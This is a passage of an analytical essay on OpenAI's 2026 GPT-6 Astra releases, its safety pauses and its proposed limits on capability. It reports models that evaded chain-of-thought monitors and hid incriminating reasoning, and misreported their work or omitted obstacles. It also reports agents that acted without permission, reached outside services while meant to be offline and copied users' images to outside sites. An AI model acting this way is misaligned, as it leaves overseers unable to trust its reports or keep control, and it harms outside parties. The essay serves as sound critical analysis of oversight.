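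The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI can answer that by then it had specified the safeguards, so the rule no longer required a halt. This is a fair reading, but it shows how much the rule leaves to the company. Within four weeks, OpenAI set the standard for its first Critical model, tested the model against it and decided that the model had passed, all while preparing the model for sale. Outside testers helped, but OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

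The evidence for that judgement was better than for many earlier releases. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. But a model can evidently improve on the failure its developer has studied and get worse on a related one. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software that other organisations depend on.

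OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release reported that Astra had become harder to monitor, a less noticed finding that bears more directly on learning from use. The model had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

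In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but misbehaviour may have fallen by less than that if the monitor catches a smaller share of Astra's. For example, if the older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 90 per cent, it raises 90 flags. If the newer one misbehaves 75 times and the monitor catches 60 per cent, it raises 45, so flags halve while misbehaviour falls by only a quarter. OpenAI's evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it had asked for evasion, so the effect on ordinary tasks may be small. But iterative deployment depends on developers noticing failures, and they will learn less from each failure if their models become harder to read.

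OpenAI released Astra in stages. A few organisations got it first, and other paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, with wider access for defenders planned later. This order was meant to give defenders a head start, as was Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. But for everything except the hacking abilities, a few days between stages left little time to learn from the first users before the next ones arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that at this level of capability "safety has to become our top priority", according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

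### Warnings from inside OpenAI

Three days after the release, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay in which its chief scientist, Pachocki, called the present "a time that calls for extreme caution". He was concerned that nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. Over the next few years, he expected further jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, from systems that would increasingly drive their own development. His description of progress as jumps is hard to square with OpenAI's claim of continuity, though the series may still be continuous.

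Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". That goes further than the June plan, which relied on coordination, and further than Anthropic's policy, whose firm promises to delay depend on competitors. But as with Altman's reservation in 2023, nobody outside the company can tell what "as needed" would require. Pachocki also gave the best argument for continuing. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". When harm is permanent, the need for defence can be a reason either to continue or to wait, because a delay can leave hospitals exposed to attackers who use somebody else's model, and haste can produce the rogue agents that the defenders then have to stop.

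OpenAI's research continued during the pauses. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per OpenAI researcher reached their highest recorded level in mid-August, when the largest training run was still on hold. This suggests that holding back one large run need not slow the automation of research. It doesn't show that the pause achieved nothing, because experiments vary in importance and some of these may have been about safety. People also still supervised the automated work closely. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

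OpenAI took a stricter position on AI that improves itself with no human direction. In a post that Business Today quotes, it wrote that this was not happening yet and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". It said the decision to proceed should depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices". This departed from OpenAI's usual approach of trying a weak version and correcting the mistakes. It proposed to show first that the step was safe, because people might lose practical control over how AI develops and be unable to get it back.

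The line is hard to locate because OpenAI ruled out only *fully* autonomous self-improvement while working towards an automated researcher in partial steps. If agents need help on half of their tasks this year, a quarter next year and an eighth the year after, they don't become fully autonomous in any single year, and there is no obvious moment to hold the democratic debate.

Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government, joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in September. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which the foundation says oversees safety practices across the whole company. A day later, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry,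 including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano thought that if AI systems did all the research, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the years since 2017, when researchers introduced the design behind today's language models. That would be about 18 times the usual speed, though he acknowledged that the evidence for such rapid acceleration was uncertain. He also thought that training by trial and reward could teach systems to seek resources, undermine human control and conceal what they are doing. He expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and thought that most people might die as a result.

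Christiano was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI, and said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing the company's practices. But OpenAI had earlier mentioned irrecoverable loss as the far end of a range of harms, and now a member of the committee that oversees its safety work was describing it as a near-term danger that the company had not adequately addressed. He asked people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders could not verify much of its conduct over Astra.

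### The second pause and the withheld model

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Monitoring flagged the behaviour after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. In July, the security alert that exposed the Hugging Face breach had come eight days after the models got in. Cutting that delay to 15 minutes is a large improvement and good evidence that the company had learned. Stopping the run took longer, and an agent that works at machine speed can do a great deal in two hours. If the alert was among the most severe, OpenAI took about five times as long as its new 30-minute standard allows.

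OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most powerful models, its second pause in three months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

The same week, OpenAI disclosed the findings of a review of its agents' past behaviour. It had contacted dozens of organisations whose websites its agents might have used improperly, and some owners had had to remove unwanted posts. Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* reports that in at least 53 cases an agent had also copied an image from a ChatGPT user's activity to an outside website. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, but the company acknowledged that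 this permission did not cover copying their images to other sites. OpenAI was trying to get the images removed. The links were unlisted, so perhaps nobody had opened them, but removing the images would not delete any copies people had already saved.

On 28 September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. The model had not been involved in the training incident, but it had done worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. Reuters reported that it was more deceptive, sometimes misreported what it had or had not done, and pressed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was also less inclined to give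 up on difficult work, which was an improvement. OpenAI had to choose between persistence and restraint, and persistence had helped cause the Hugging Face incident.

The decision was better than the one OpenAI made in April 2025, when it launched a sycophantic update despite its testers' doubts. This time it had a test for the fault and acted on the result before any customer used the model. Customers also lost little, since they still had GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI had released two smaller GPT-6 models the week before.

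The experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the halt. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone would debate the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less impressed by talk of slowing down and called for enforceable rules set by governments.

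Barez also said that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the underlying cause, so developers need evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. This matters for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor OpenAI released on 17 November, seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1. By then OpenAI had cut off its most capable systems' internet access and resumed training them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

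OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented a better and cheaper model for professional work. The company's safety documentation, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 from release, though OpenAI may well have found it milder. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and was better at evading monitors in some tests. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers. Mowshowitz argued that because aligning models gets harder as they improve, similar scores mean that developers are falling behind.

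GPT-6.2 Astra, like its predecessor, was rated Critical for cybersecurity. It was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement. It went on sale ten weeks after Pachocki called for extreme caution.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. After resigning, he published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Reuters reported its argument in The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. Robinson wrote that OpenAI relies heavily on iterative deployment, releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, and that it takes too little care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". "The time for trial and error is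 over," he concluded. He argued that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation, and that developers should put more into safety research before they build more capable systems.

Both industries learned a great deal from their accidents, and airlines still do, but they differ from AI in how much they must establish beforehand. An aircraft maker has to show regulators that any failure capable of destroying an airliner is extremely improbable, which by convention means less than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 10,000 airliners flying ten hours a day would take 27 years to log that many hours. That is too long to establish the figure by flying passengers and counting crashes, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components and the number of backups. When a crash happens anyway, independent investigators publish the cause, and a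 regulator can ground the fleet whether or not the maker agrees.

AI lacks two things that aviation has. The first is an independent investigator, which governments could create and which would presumably have published the wiki incident without waiting for Reuters. The second is a scientific way to calculate how often a system will fail from the properties of its parts. Nobody can do this for how often a language model will deceive its user, so no developer could now produce the kind of proof that an aircraft maker does. Robinson's critics can say that his standard would therefore stop the most advanced work. He might accept that for now, since he also argues that capabilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment.

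His slogan is too broad for most uses of OpenAI's products. The company learned how people misused GPT-3, and how its safeguards weakened in long conversations, largely by observing real use. The slogan fits much better where a single error could cause permanent harm. OpenAI had accepted this in 2025, when it wrote that it might need safeguards against harms that had never happened.

OpenAI did not dispute his description in its reply. A spokesperson said that the company was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. There is some evidence for this, since tests led OpenAI to delay Astra and withhold GPT-6.1. But both pauses in training followed incidents that affected outsiders or could have affected them, so OpenAI learned from the incidents themselves that its models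 were more capable than it could safely manage.

### A changed plan or a changed schedule

In 2023, Altman reserved the right to change OpenAI's plans for continuous deployment if the downsides came to outweigh the benefits. OpenAI appeared to act on that reservation in 2026, when it held back one model and restricted the most dangerous abilities of another. It also twice stopped training, which Altman's wording had not clearly covered. In a September post, OpenAI made a general promise to respond to unacceptable risks by "slowing or stopping our development or deployment" of systems that it could not sufficiently safeguard.

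But OpenAI never announced that the balance had shifted. In July it had said that the value of iterative deployment had been reinforced, and after withholding GPT-6.1 it released a successor within two months. Withholding a model that fails its tests is also part of iterative deployment, because a company that released every model regardless of the results would not be learning from its releases. OpenAI is best described as having kept its method and raised the conditions for each step. It acted on part of the reservation by slowing down when it saw particular dangers, but it did not make the larger change of plan that Altman had described.

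More of the learning now happens during training and internal use, before any customer sees the model. This protects customers, but Altman had said that gradual release was also meant to give the public time to understand and adapt to each new system. People have less time to do so if they don't know that a model exists while it is being tested internally.

Withholding a release also does not address harm that starts inside the laboratory. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants its development to be safe everywhere but has "an extremely high bar" for models that it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A higher bar for release is sensible when a model can only answer questions. But a model that can attack other organisations from inside the laboratory can harm people who never use it, so the bar for running it at all has to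 rise as well. Pausing training does address this danger, so the pauses were a more important departure from OpenAI's earlier practice than withholding the model, although the withheld model attracted at least as much attention.

### Limits on capability

According to Infocom, Altman and Brockman later proposed a more lasting arrangement, in which shared safety standards would include limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. They argued that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They thought society should decide how far superintelligence should surpass human intelligence.

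This is the closest OpenAI has come to supplying the trigger that its 2023 plan lacked. The proof would come before the step, which is necessary if the step might be irreversible. The limit would rise with evidence, much like the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo had recommended. The criteria for crossing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which is a good choice because OpenAI had found that monitoring was getting harder.

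To measure capability, OpenAI favoured perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as though it were always choosing between ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. One advantage of the measure is that it changes more smoothly than success at particular tasks.

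It also has serious weaknesses, some of which Pachocki acknowledged. Laboratories cannot easily compare their figures, and perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The Hugging Face incident illustrates the second problem. The prototype behind it was similar in scale to a model OpenAI had already released, and some of the behaviour that contributed to the breach had become more common during reinforcement learning. A limit based on perplexity alone might never have been triggered. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

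Common limits would help with the problem Anthropic cites for not stopping alone. OpenAI said that it had lost ground to competitors by pausing, and that it had decided to pause without knowing whether they held themselves to similar standards. But Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. President Trump had told reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", the Los Angeles Times reported. Unless a government enforced the limits, companies could ignore them or stop observing them at any time.
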